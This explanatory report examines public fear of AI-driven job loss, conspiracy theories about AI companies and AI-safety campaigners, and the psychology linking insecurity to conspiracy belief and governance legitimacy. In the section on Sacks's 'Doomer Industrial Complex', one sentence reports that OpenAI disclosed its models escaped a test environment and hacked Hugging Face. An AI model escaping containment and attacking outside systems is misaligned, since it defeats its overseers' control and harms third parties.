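# AI job fears, conspiracy theories and the legitimacy of AI governance

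## What job fear, conspiracy belief and legitimacy mean here

AI governance is the laws, standards and oversight that governments and other institutions use to try to steer artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harm. These rules work better when the public accepts them, but much of the public is uneasy about AI, often because of what it may do to jobs. Some people go further and attribute the threat to a secret plot by AI companies, governments, or the researchers and campaigners who push for AI safety. There are three competing views of this suspicion. Some people think economic insecurity causes it. Others think politicians and long-standing distrust cause it, and that people's finances matter much less. A third group argues that much of the suspicion is reasonable.

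### Conspiracy theory, conspiracy belief, conspiracy mentality

Douglas, Uscinski and colleagues (2019) define a conspiracy as a secret plot by two or more powerful actors, and a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an important event or state of affairs by such a plot. Their definition, in *Understanding Conspiracy Theories*, a review of research across psychology, political science and neighbouring fields, leaves open whether the theory is true. Watergate was a real conspiracy, so anyone who alleged it before it was proven held a true conspiracy theory. Conspiracy theories can accuse any group that the accuser sees as powerful and malevolent, including companies and charities as well as governments. Douglas and colleagues warn that the label can neutralise a valid concern by making the person who raises it look irrational, and philosophers dispute whether conspiracy theories as such are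 irrational.

Conspiracy belief means accepting one or more particular conspiracy theories. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with claims about specific plots. One item in the review begins "There was an official campaign by MI6 to assassinate Princess Diana" (MI6 is Britain's foreign intelligence service), and respondents answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by plots. In a typical item, respondents rate how true it is that much "important information is deliberately concealed from the public out of self-interest", with no event or culprit named. The concept grew out of the finding that people who accept one conspiracy theory tend to accept others, even unrelated ones.

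Both measures have weaknesses that matter for AI. Someone asked about a specific plot may never have thought about it, in which case their answer doesn't reflect a settled opinion. The general scales combine the belief that malevolent groups are conspiring with the belief that official accounts are false, a problem Douglas and colleagues regard as unresolved. Someone can believe that a ministry's forecast of AI job losses is wrong without suspecting a plot. "They hide things from us" is also close to a statement of distrust, so a study that finds that people with a strong conspiracy mentality distrust their government may partly have measured the same attitude twice.

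### Four economic worries

People who tell a pollster that AI will take jobs may mean different things. The narrowest fear is of losing one's present job, though a similar one may be open with another employer. Occupation insecurity is the fear that the whole occupation will vanish or change, so that moving to another employer would not help. A translator with a secure contract can feel it strongly. Precarity is a felt lack of financial security and stability, and it may have nothing to do with technology, as with a courier on short contracts. Economic anxiety is a broader worry about one's own or the country's economic prospects, whether or not any loss has occurred, so a retired teacher on a safe pension can have it.

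Pollsters sometimes ask about different job fears separately. In August 2023 the US polling firm Gallup (2023) asked 491 workers whether they worried about several things happening to them personally in the near future. It found that 22% worried about technology making their job obsolete, 20% about being laid off, and 31% about having their benefits cut. The first two figures are nearly equal, but they may not represent the same people. These differences matter for any theory that links insecurity to conspiracy belief, because the theory could hold for people who cannot pay their bills but not for people who are only pessimistic about the labour market.

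### Two senses of legitimacy

In survey research, an authority has legitimacy when the public accepts that it is entitled to make rules. Philosophers ask whether it is in fact entitled, whatever the public thinks. An authority can have public acceptance without entitlement, or entitlement without acceptance. A popular strongman may have no right to rule, and an AI regulator that parliament set up lawfully and that acts fairly may lose public acceptance over a false rumour that AI companies secretly wrote its rules. If the rumour is true, the public is responding to a real defect, and a campaign to win back its confidence without fixing the defect would be a kind of deception. A survey can show that acceptance has fallen, but not whether it ought to have.

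Many surveys measure acceptance indirectly by asking about institutional trust, which is the expectation that bodies such as parliaments, courts, regulators and the press will act competently and fairly. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. People's answers about AI may therefore partly reflect their opinion of the government or hospital that uses it.

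People also differ in whether they judge a government by its results, such as jobs, prices and safety, or by its procedures, such as whether elections are fair, whether those affected get a hearing and whether courts can overrule it. If a government allows AI to reduce the number of office jobs, a voter who judges by results will hold the losses against it. A voter who judges by procedures may accept the same losses if parliament debated them openly, but may reject even generous compensation if ministers agreed it privately with AI companies. Job losses first affect judgments about results, whereas conspiracy theories mostly attack procedures, since they allege that someone made the real decision in secret.

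### Job fear in the polls of 2026

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted from 22 to 28 June. Asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years, 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% said more. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, gives a higher share for the next ten years, with 79% expecting fewer jobs, up from 73% the year before. Quinnipiac University (2026) found the steepest rise when it asked about the number of job opportunities for people, with 56% expecting a decrease in April 2025 and 70% in March 2026. The finding is fairly secure because three pollsters using different wordings got the same direction and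 roughly similar levels. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73% in two years, compared with a rise from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over.

Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026) reported in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The news agency dpa-AFX (2026) called that a new high. Some of the rise may be noise, because the sample is small. Only 507 of the 1,200 adults Gallup (2026) interviewed by telephone from 3 to 24 August had jobs, and Gallup puts the margin of error at five points either way even for a group of 600. Carrier Management (2026) reported in April that, on a separate Gallup question, 18% of workers thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology,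 automation, robots or AI would eliminate their current job within five years.

Seven in ten Americans expect the country to lose jobs to AI over a decade or two. This is a forecast about the country and doesn't show that they are worried, so a headline saying that seven in ten fear losing their own jobs to AI would be wrong. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how many people feel personally exposed, which is the focus of most psychological theories of insecurity. The higher figures may be more relevant to how people judge a government's handling of the economy.

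Pessimism about jobs extends well beyond the United States. A Pew survey of 37 countries found that more people expect AI to cause job loss than growth, and that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert and colleagues, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers in Europe, according to Stan (2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*).

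### Displacement so far

Far fewer people report having lost work to AI than expect to lose it. In a nationally representative US poll of 1,250 employed adults, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, another 6% got jobs that AI created, and 9% got promotions linked to it. The poll understates job losses because it excludes anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another.

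Gallup asked laid-off workers the main reason for their layoff, and only 1% mentioned AI or automation, as Fox Business reported in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. This is probably also an underestimate. Many of those workers named restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and HR Dive quotes Gallup's caution that AI may have influenced such decisions even when workers weren't told. Gallup also found that 13% of laid-off workers came from the technology industry, about double the industry's share of the employed workforce. That is consistent with an AI effect but also with several other explanations.

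Employment statistics don't depend on what workers know about their employers' motives. In *AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no significant shift in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A measure this broad could still miss losses in a few small occupations.

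In a New York Times essay of June 2026, which Roytburg summarises, Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, argues that fear of machines has repeatedly outpaced actual job displacement. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in the 1810s. In the 1920s audiences flocked to *R.U.R.*, a play in which robots rebel against their makers. Journalists blamed factory machines for the downturn of 1957–58 and named it the "Automation Recession", though later accounts treat it as an ordinary cyclical dip. Shiller adds that fear itself can harm the economy. Only about 2% of American households owned stock in 1929, so in his view the crash could not have caused the Great Depression. He argues that the Depression deepened because people suddenly became unsure of their future income and their spending collapsed.

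The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about spending. A few past false alarms are weak evidence about AI, which can take on far more kinds of office work than a loom could, and displacement may still follow the fear. Small job losses by 2026 also don't disprove a prediction about 2036 or 2046. The point about spending doesn't depend on the history of machines. If frightened households and firms spend less, jobs may disappear even where AI replaces nobody, so the fear should be taken seriously whether or not it is accurate.

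Shiller also objects that the present fear comes from the people building AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has said that most white-collar automation is 12 to 18 months away. According to Roytburg, both have since backed away from those timelines. An office worker who fears losing their job may therefore simply have believed what executives said in public. Job fear involves a conspiracy theory only if the worker also believes that people are secretly arranging the job losses.

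### How to read r, d and a mediation result

Studies that connect job fear, conspiracy belief and trust mostly report one of three statistics. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, so an *r* of 0.3 means 9%. A standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.5, about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average. A mediation result splits an association into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable, such as powerlessness, the sense that one cannot influence what happens. Suppose one standard deviation more job fear goes with 0.4 of a standard deviation more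 powerlessness and, among people with equal job fear, one standard deviation more powerlessness goes with 0.3 of a standard deviation more conspiracy belief. The part that passes through powerlessness is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. This calculation does not establish that job fear causes conspiracy belief through powerlessness. A survey taken at a single moment can produce much the same numbers if conspiracy belief makes people feel powerless. Even in an experiment that raises job fear at random, powerlessness still varies for other reasons.

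### The hypothesised chain

The concern that AI job fears will undermine AI governance by way of conspiracy theories is a hypothesis with three separate links:

1. **Job fear to conspiracy belief.** People who fear that AI will take their work become readier to accept that a plot lies behind it.
2. **Conspiracy belief to lost legitimacy.** People who accept such a plot stop regarding the authorities that make the rules as entitled to make them.
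3. **Job fear straight to lost legitimacy.** People who fear for their work withdraw their acceptance from a government that fails to protect them, and no plot enters into it.

Polls like those above measure the starting point but don't test any of the links. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Fear may have caused the distrust, but it may equally be that people who already thought employers were ruthless came to expect them to use AI to cut staff, or that the same news caused both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or change the fear in an experiment and see whether conspiracy belief and trust change with it.

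## The conspiracy theories told about AI companies and AI safety

Some people believe that AI companies are destroying jobs on purpose to make the public dependent on state payments. Others suspect governments and companies of using AI to watch and control the population. Still others believe that warnings about AI are a pretext for global control or for shutting out competitors, or that opposition to AI and data centres serves China. The theories about those who warn of AI's dangers have had by far the most powerful promoters, including the president of the United States.

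### Destroying jobs to create dependence

According to one conspiracy theory, AI companies are developing AI to eliminate jobs because they want people to depend on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. Supporters of the payment in the technology industry present it as a remedy for job losses. Benjamin Dow, a management professor who studies conspiracy belief, described the theory on 16 November 2026 in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip*. Dow finds it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information or acting in their own interest. He thinks the theory goes much further, because it makes a coordinated plot the only explanation for why anyone is developing AI. His article names nobody who has spread the theory and gives no audience figures, so it's decent evidence that the theory exists,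 but not that many people have heard of it.

People can judge the same technologists harshly without alleging a plot. Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, offered a possible explanation on 30 March 2025 of why transhumanists (who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits) and accelerationists (who want AI to advance as fast as possible) so often favour basic income. *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025) suggests they think that most people's possible endeavours aren't really worth anything, so giving them money seems humane. Whoever pays could also "just cut off the spigot" if supporting everyone became too expensive. Bryson is guessing at the attitude behind a proposal that its supporters make openly, and alleges no secret plan. But a reader would only have to add the assumption that the job losses are meant to create dependence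 to arrive at the theory Dow describes. A badly worded survey question could easily count both views as the same belief.

### Watching and controlling the population

The surveillance theory appears more clearly in psychologists' questionnaires than in any well-known speech or post. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) divide AI conspiracy theories into two broad types. In one, powerful people use AI for malicious ends such as tracking citizens, and in the other, AI may eventually control humanity. They report that such theories are easy to find on social media. In one survey item, they ask whether governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, in breach of their privacy rights.

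That item doesn't mention secrecy. Someone thinking of face recognition cameras or software that logs keystrokes at work could agree with it without believing in a plot, and some such suspicions have a factual basis. In another item, AI itself is the conspirator, intentionally collecting information to monitor and control humanity. These are quite different beliefs, but people who accepted the items about human conspirators tended to accept the items about AI too (*r* = 0.78), so Zhao and colleagues combined them into a single score. That score can't show how many people hold the surveillance theory in particular.

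### Warnings as a pretext

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. On 14 September 2026 the conservative American magazine The New American published Paul Dragu's article on the latest warnings, *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, 2026). Dragu asks in the headline whether the warnings might instead be "a Scheme for Control", and the question in the summary line is whether they are an excuse for global control. These questions don't commit anyone to an answer, but they introduce the suspicion to readers who hadn't thought of it.

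Four days earlier, the blogger Jim Stewartson had accused the AI companies themselves. *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026) calls the extinction warnings "psyops", or psychological operations, a military term for manipulating what a population believes. His account starts in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that a chatbot had become sentient and Google fired him. In Stewartson's view, OpenAI and Anthropic then adopted and built on the myth of a hidden being inside the machine. He also complains about an AI investor's alarming post of February 2026, which he says got well over 100 million views. That view count doesn't show how many people share his suspicion of such warnings.

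### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that public distrust of AI wasn't organic. He blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups with money from wealthy effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages donors to use data and reason to do the most good, and some of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes such as rogue AI.

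*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimates that they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and identifies Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest funder.

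Sacks's evidence that this money had changed public opinion was that 83% of poll respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". This is weak evidence, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people answer. Testing the claim would require checking whether opinion worsened after the groups spent the money, or worsened most among people who had seen their material.

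Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism and is sympathetic to it, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt portrayed. The hundreds of groups on Weiss-Blatt's map include university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt still considers the movement top-down rather than grassroots. She and Adelstein could both be right, since a few donors can fund hundreds of groups that don't coordinate with each other.

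The funding also isn't very secret, since an outside researcher can name the donors and estimate the total. Open Philanthropy has paid for research at OpenAI and Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, which would be a strange use of money for a campaign to turn the public against AI. Critics can fairly object that the movement depends on so few donors, but this doesn't make it a conspiracy.

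Adelstein's best argument is that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about other things. If a campaign about "Godlike" AI had created the public's distrust, one would expect the public to repeat its message. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. By then, though, people had a reason for concern that didn't come from a donor-funded campaign. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, also said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

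### Trump's statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In had already suggested that the growing alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Anyone can download and run open-source models, so they compete with the models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The suggestion about open-source AI is the competitive version of the pretext theory, in which the leading companies frighten the public to get rules that hold back their rivals.

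In a series of social media posts on Monday 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Read literally, he was claiming that China gains from the conspiracy, without claiming that China runs it. He didn't identify the conspirators in that sentence, and The Skeptic notes that he offered no evidence of a plot.

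On the same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told an audience of thousands of executives, investors and founders that "the robots will not be taking over". According to Basu, he accused Democrats in his posts of stirring up the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which he also calls hoaxes.

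He repeated the charge before a much larger audience on 22 September, at the United Nations General Assembly. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any attempt to construct "a globalist scheme to control" AI. "Globalist" is a hostile term for people who supposedly want world institutions to overrule nations. Trump added that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12-year claim to a 2018 UN report, which was about the danger of warming passing 1.5 degrees Celsius. The comparison also doesn't fit Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run AI companies and didn't write that report.

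Supporters of international AI oversight were campaigning in public. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for more oversight from the same stage less than an hour earlier. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had urged binding safety measures, and that Altman and Amodei were due to brief the UN Security Council the next day in a livestreamed session. One can oppose such measures without alleging a scheme, on the grounds that they might slow American companies or weaken national control. Trump also made the first of these arguments.

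Like the United States, China had declined to support the call for binding measures. That is evidence against the claim that international rules are a Chinese project. The narrower claim, that China would benefit if protests stopped Americans from building data centres, could still be true without anyone conspiring.

### Theories that point in opposite directions

In the theories about jobs and surveillance, the accused are the organisations that build or use AI. Sacks and Trump accuse people who want to restrain those organisations. The pretext theory can be used against either group, since Stewartson blames the companies and Dragu raises the possibility of global control. Anthropic can be a villain in nearly all of these theories because it both builds advanced AI and warns about it.

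Even political allies disagree about the motive. If the "psyop" is a response to competition from open-source AI, the leading companies must expect to profit from regulation. But Trump suggested it would ruin them, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He doesn't object to all government control of AI, however. He boasted that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things.

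Only the theory about jobs rests directly on job fear, because in that theory the job losses are the conspirators' method. A retired person with a good pension could believe the surveillance theory as easily as an anxious office worker. Sacks's theory competes with job fear as an explanation, since it attributes public distrust of AI to wealthy donors rather than to any threat to people's livelihoods. A study that combined all these beliefs into one score would group people who want much stricter rules for AI companies with people who think such rules are the plot.

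### How many people believe them

No national poll appears to have measured belief in any of these theories. The nearest figures come from studies that psychologists designed for other purposes. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans recruited online, and the average on their ten items was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint is 4, so the average participant leaned towards disagreeing. The average doesn't show what share of participants believed the theories, and the sample wasn't representative.

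The answers also depend heavily on the kind of AI people have in mind. In an experiment with 400 participants, Zhao and colleagues described a fictional shopping app and measured conspiracy beliefs about it, such as the belief that governments or corporations used it to collect personal information to control society. The average was 2.83 among participants who read that the app needed users' instructions and 3.74 among those who read that it could act without them. A single national percentage would need careful interpretation, because a few sentences about a shopping app can move the average by almost a point.

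*Dark Future* (Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 30-item scale of AI conspiracy beliefs and reported higher scores among 788 people in Türkiye, surveyed in May and June 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 3.73 and men 3.56. The participants had answered advertisements on Facebook, WhatsApp and internet forums, their average age was 25, and about half were undergraduates, so the scores don't represent the country as a whole. The subscale on global control, which probably comes closest to measuring belief in a plot, had the lowest averages, at 3.54 for women and 3.30 for men. The subscale on human labour and intelligence averaged 3.99 for women and 3.82 for men.

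Scores on the full scale correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI replacing jobs (0.65, or about 42% shared variation) than with general conspiracy beliefs (0.51, or about 26%). Perhaps people who fear for their jobs are more likely to believe in AI plots, but the scale may also partly measure fear. One item that Lin and colleagues wrote for it, that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans, is a prediction that doesn't involve a conspiracy.

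American polls measure worry about AI, which sets only a rough upper limit on how many people think the danger is a hoax. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were concerned about AI's danger to humanity, and few of them are likely to think that danger is a hoax. Probably no more than about a quarter of Americans do. The share may be far smaller, because the remaining 27% must include people who think the risk is small or have no opinion. The same poll found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, so Trump's speech a week earlier had not persuaded most of the public that such standards were a scheme.

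YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, between Trump's posts and his UN speech. Republicans may have been following Trump, or they may already have been less worried. A person can also think the risks are less than very serious without believing that anyone invented them.

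### The forecast of 2023

Douglas Yeung, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, predicted much of this in RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023). He thought AI would attract conspiracy theories because nobody could fully explain how it reached its answers, which left room for people to invent explanations. Conspiracy theories also need conspirators, and people already distrusted the large technology companies and government agencies behind AI. The theories that followed about jobs and surveillance have the targets he expected.

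Yeung also warned that rival states or companies might spread such theories as propaganda, as Russia did when it claimed that mpox was an American bioweapon. But the theories with the most prominent promoters have come from within American politics, and reporters have traced none of them to a foreign government. Yeung thought violence was "practically to be expected", citing the attacks on British mobile phone masts that followed false claims about 5G and COVID-19. How well that prediction has held up depends on why people attack AI targets.

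Yeung did not foresee that a president would use a conspiracy theory against people asking for safeguards. He wanted researchers, developers and advocacy groups to give the public accurate information before false stories took hold. Sacks and Trump describe some of those people as the conspirators, so anyone who believes their theories has a reason to distrust that information.

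## The view that insecurity and powerlessness make people believe

Sacks and Trump have very large audiences, but only some of the people who hear a conspiracy theory accept it. Many psychologists explain this by arguing that conspiracy theories meet needs people have when they feel confused, unsafe or powerless. If they are right, a threat to people's livelihoods should make more of them believe. These psychologists see belief as an understandable, though often unsuccessful, way of coping with a bad situation, and not necessarily as a sign of stupidity or illness.

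### Three needs

Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka set out a widely used version of this view in 2017. They proposed that conspiracy theories appeal to people who can't satisfy three kinds of psychological need. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues call these needs epistemic, existential and social in *Reasons to Believe* (2024).

The epistemic need is to understand what is happening. When information is missing or confusing, a conspiracy theory offers a neat explanation that covers everything. Suppose a company announces that AI will transform it but doesn't say which jobs will go. An employee might decide that the managers already have a list and are hiding it. That explanation makes sense to the employee, and it may be true.

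The existential need is to feel safe and in control. People can't do anything about a threat that seems random, but they can hope to expose or resist one that somebody is deliberately creating. The social need is to belong, and to think well of oneself and one's group. A laid-off translator who blames a plot doesn't have to blame themselves. A group that believes it is the victim of a plot can feel morally superior to the plotters, and lonely people may find company among fellow believers.

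A study by the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen, described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, suggests that feeling included makes people more suspicious if they are uncertain about themselves, although one might expect belonging to make conspiracy theories less appealing. Perhaps people who feel part of a group worry more about harm to it. If so, a close-knit workforce could be more suspicious of its employer's AI plans than freelancers with equally insecure work would be.

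### Threat and the search for a culprit

In van Prooijen's own account, conspiracy belief begins with a threatening event that makes people anxious and weakens their sense of control, so they start looking for causes. They tend to settle on a group they regard as hostile, whose secret actions would explain the event. Conspiracy belief therefore requires a suspect as well as fear. AI executives are easy to suspect because they have publicly predicted large job losses.

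A run of technology failures in November 2026 shows how such a search can start. According to Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026), Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the air traffic control system and a National Security Agency network all had outages that month. People speculated that the failures were linked, and even lawmakers asked whether the public was getting the full story. Officials found no evidence of a connection or of coordinated cyberattacks. It was sensible to ask whether so many failures had a common cause, so Van Prooijen's theory is more useful for explaining why some people still believe in a hostile culprit after investigators have found no sign of one.

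Abadi, van Prooijen and colleagues (2024) report in *Anti-establishment sentiments* that perceived realistic and symbolic threats predict conspiracy mentality. Realistic threats are to things like income and safety, and symbolic threats are to values and ways of life. AI could be both kinds of threat to an illustrator who fears losing commissions and thinks machine-made pictures degrade the craft.

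Experiments on control offer a more direct test. Earlier researchers had found that threatening people's sense of control increased conspiracy belief. But *The Influence of Control on Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (van Prooijen and Acker, 2015) points out that those researchers hadn't ruled out the possibility that strengthening people's sense of control reduces belief. Scientific American's *People Drawn to Conspiracy Theories Share a Cluster of Psychological Features* describes a 2015 Dutch experiment in which some students wrote about a time when they had felt out of control, some about a time when they had felt completely in control, and the rest about last night's dinner. The researchers then asked about a troubled project to build a metro line in Amsterdam. Students who had recalled being in control were less likely than either of the other groups to accept conspiracy theories about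 the project, for example that the city council was stealing from it.

This result is encouraging for anyone hoping to reduce conspiracy belief, since a few minutes of writing made a difference. It is better evidence that feeling in control lowers suspicion than that feeling powerless raises it, because the difference was between the students who felt in control and everyone else. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it would persist under a real threat to someone's income.

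### Precarity and distrust of authorities

For some people, the threat comes from their everyday living conditions rather than a single event. In *Of precarity and conspiracy*, Adam-Troian, Chayinska and colleagues argue that precarity makes people distrust the authorities, and that this distrust makes conspiracy theories more believable.

Adam-Troian and colleagues distinguish precarity from poverty. The concept of precarity goes back to interviews that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and a colleague conducted with workers in colonial Algeria. Peasants supported themselves and knew roughly what each season would bring, while uprooted rural employees depended on an employer and lived with permanent uncertainty. Adam-Troian and colleagues see similar uncertainty among the Yellow Vests, the French protesters of 2018, many of whom lived just above the poverty line and could fall below it at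 any time. By this reasoning, the people AI makes most suspicious needn't be the poorest and could include office workers on decent salaries who no longer know whether they will have a job next year.

In this model, a conspiracy theory explains to people in precarious circumstances why they are disadvantaged, gives them someone to blame, and lets them feel revenge by imagining the conspirators caught and punished. Believers care mainly about the theme that people at the top of society are deceiving or harming those at the bottom, and little about the details of the plot. The theory that AI companies want to make everyone dependent on basic income fits this theme well. More surprisingly, Sacks's theory about AI safety campaigners also fits, because its villains are billionaires.

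Adam-Troian and colleagues tested the model on three sets of survey data, each with a different measure of conspiracy belief. They used answers about elections from 21,650 people in the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes. A French poll of 1,760 people measured conspiracy mentality, and an Italian poll of 2,196 measured beliefs about Covid-19. In all three, people with more precarious lives had less trust in authorities and stronger conspiracy beliefs. Lower trust accounted for part of the association between precarity and belief, but not all of it. The associations held after the researchers adjusted for income, education and self-reported social status, so poverty and lack of schooling don't fully explain them.

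The pattern appeared with very different measures, which strengthens the evidence for it. The step from distrust to conspiracy belief is weak, especially in the French poll, because measures of conspiracy mentality partly measure distrust. The questions about elections are also a problem because suspicion of electoral fraud may be accurate in some countries. None of the three surveys can show that precarity came before distrust.

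Some experimental evidence supports a related idea. In a study by Salvador Casara and colleagues, which Adam-Troian and colleagues cite, participants expressed stronger conspiracy beliefs when the researchers presented an imaginary country with more economic inequality. This is evidence about living in an unequal society rather than about personal insecurity.

### Fear for one's occupation

Few researchers have studied occupation insecurity. *Is occupation insecurity associated with conspiracy views?* (De Witte, Van Hootegem and Roll, 2025) is probably the closest study to fear of AI at work, although the threat to people's occupations was the Covid crisis, not AI. It used a 2020 online survey of 1,324 employees in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

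Their reasoning would apply to AI with little change. Workers usually can't do much about job insecurity, because it comes from events such as recessions or from decisions made far above them, often in other countries. That makes them feel powerless. If an entire occupation is at risk, people may also expect the government to respond, and feel politically powerless when they think it won't. A conspiracy theory then helps them make sense of their situation and feel less powerless.

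The 2025 article tested two routes from occupation insecurity to conspiracy belief at the same time, one through political powerlessness and the other through relative deprivation, the feeling of being unfairly worse off than others. Occupation insecurity was associated with powerlessness, relative deprivation and conspiracy belief, but only the route through powerlessness was statistically significant. If that is right, workers who fear for their occupation become suspicious more because they think nobody in politics listens to them than because they feel they get less than their share.

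That conclusion is still tentative. The two feelings probably overlap, so their effects are hard to separate in a statistical model that includes both. Finding that one route is significant and the other isn't also doesn't prove that the two differ. In *Conspiracy blaming in the aftermath of group relative deprivation*, Bertin, Ionescu and colleagues give deprivation a central role, but they mean the sense that one's group has lost out, which a person can have without feeling personally deprived.

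The size of the association appears in an earlier article in Dutch. De Witte, Roll and Van Hootegem (2021), in *Over de gevolgen van de coronacrisis voor beroepsonzekerheid, politieke machteloosheid*, analysed what is evidently the same survey, conducted in December 2020, with a simpler model that left out relative deprivation. They measured each attitude with three statements, which people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The results were:

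- One point more occupation insecurity went with 0.30 of a point more conspiracy belief.
- One point more occupation insecurity went with 0.14 of a point more political powerlessness.
- One point more political powerlessness went with 0.31 of a point more conspiracy belief.

The indirect effect through powerlessness is 0.14 × 0.31, or about 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), only around a seventh of the association between occupation insecurity and conspiracy belief. De Witte and colleagues call this effect rather limited and suggest that powerlessness at work might explain more than powerlessness in politics. They also raise the possibility that workers feel their employer or government has broken an unwritten bargain with them. In 2021 they also suggested relative deprivation, but the later article gives it little support.

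The study's conspiracy statements were all about the coronavirus. About 13% of respondents agreed that it came from a laboratory as part of a secret plan, about 11% that someone's wish to reduce the world's population lay behind the course of the pandemic, and about 4% that the virus was a myth invented to force vaccines on people. These statements don't concern jobs or employers, so the study can't show that insecure workers blame a plot for their insecurity. Supporters of the theory could arguably count this in its favour, because it suggests that insecurity at work may affect beliefs about other things.

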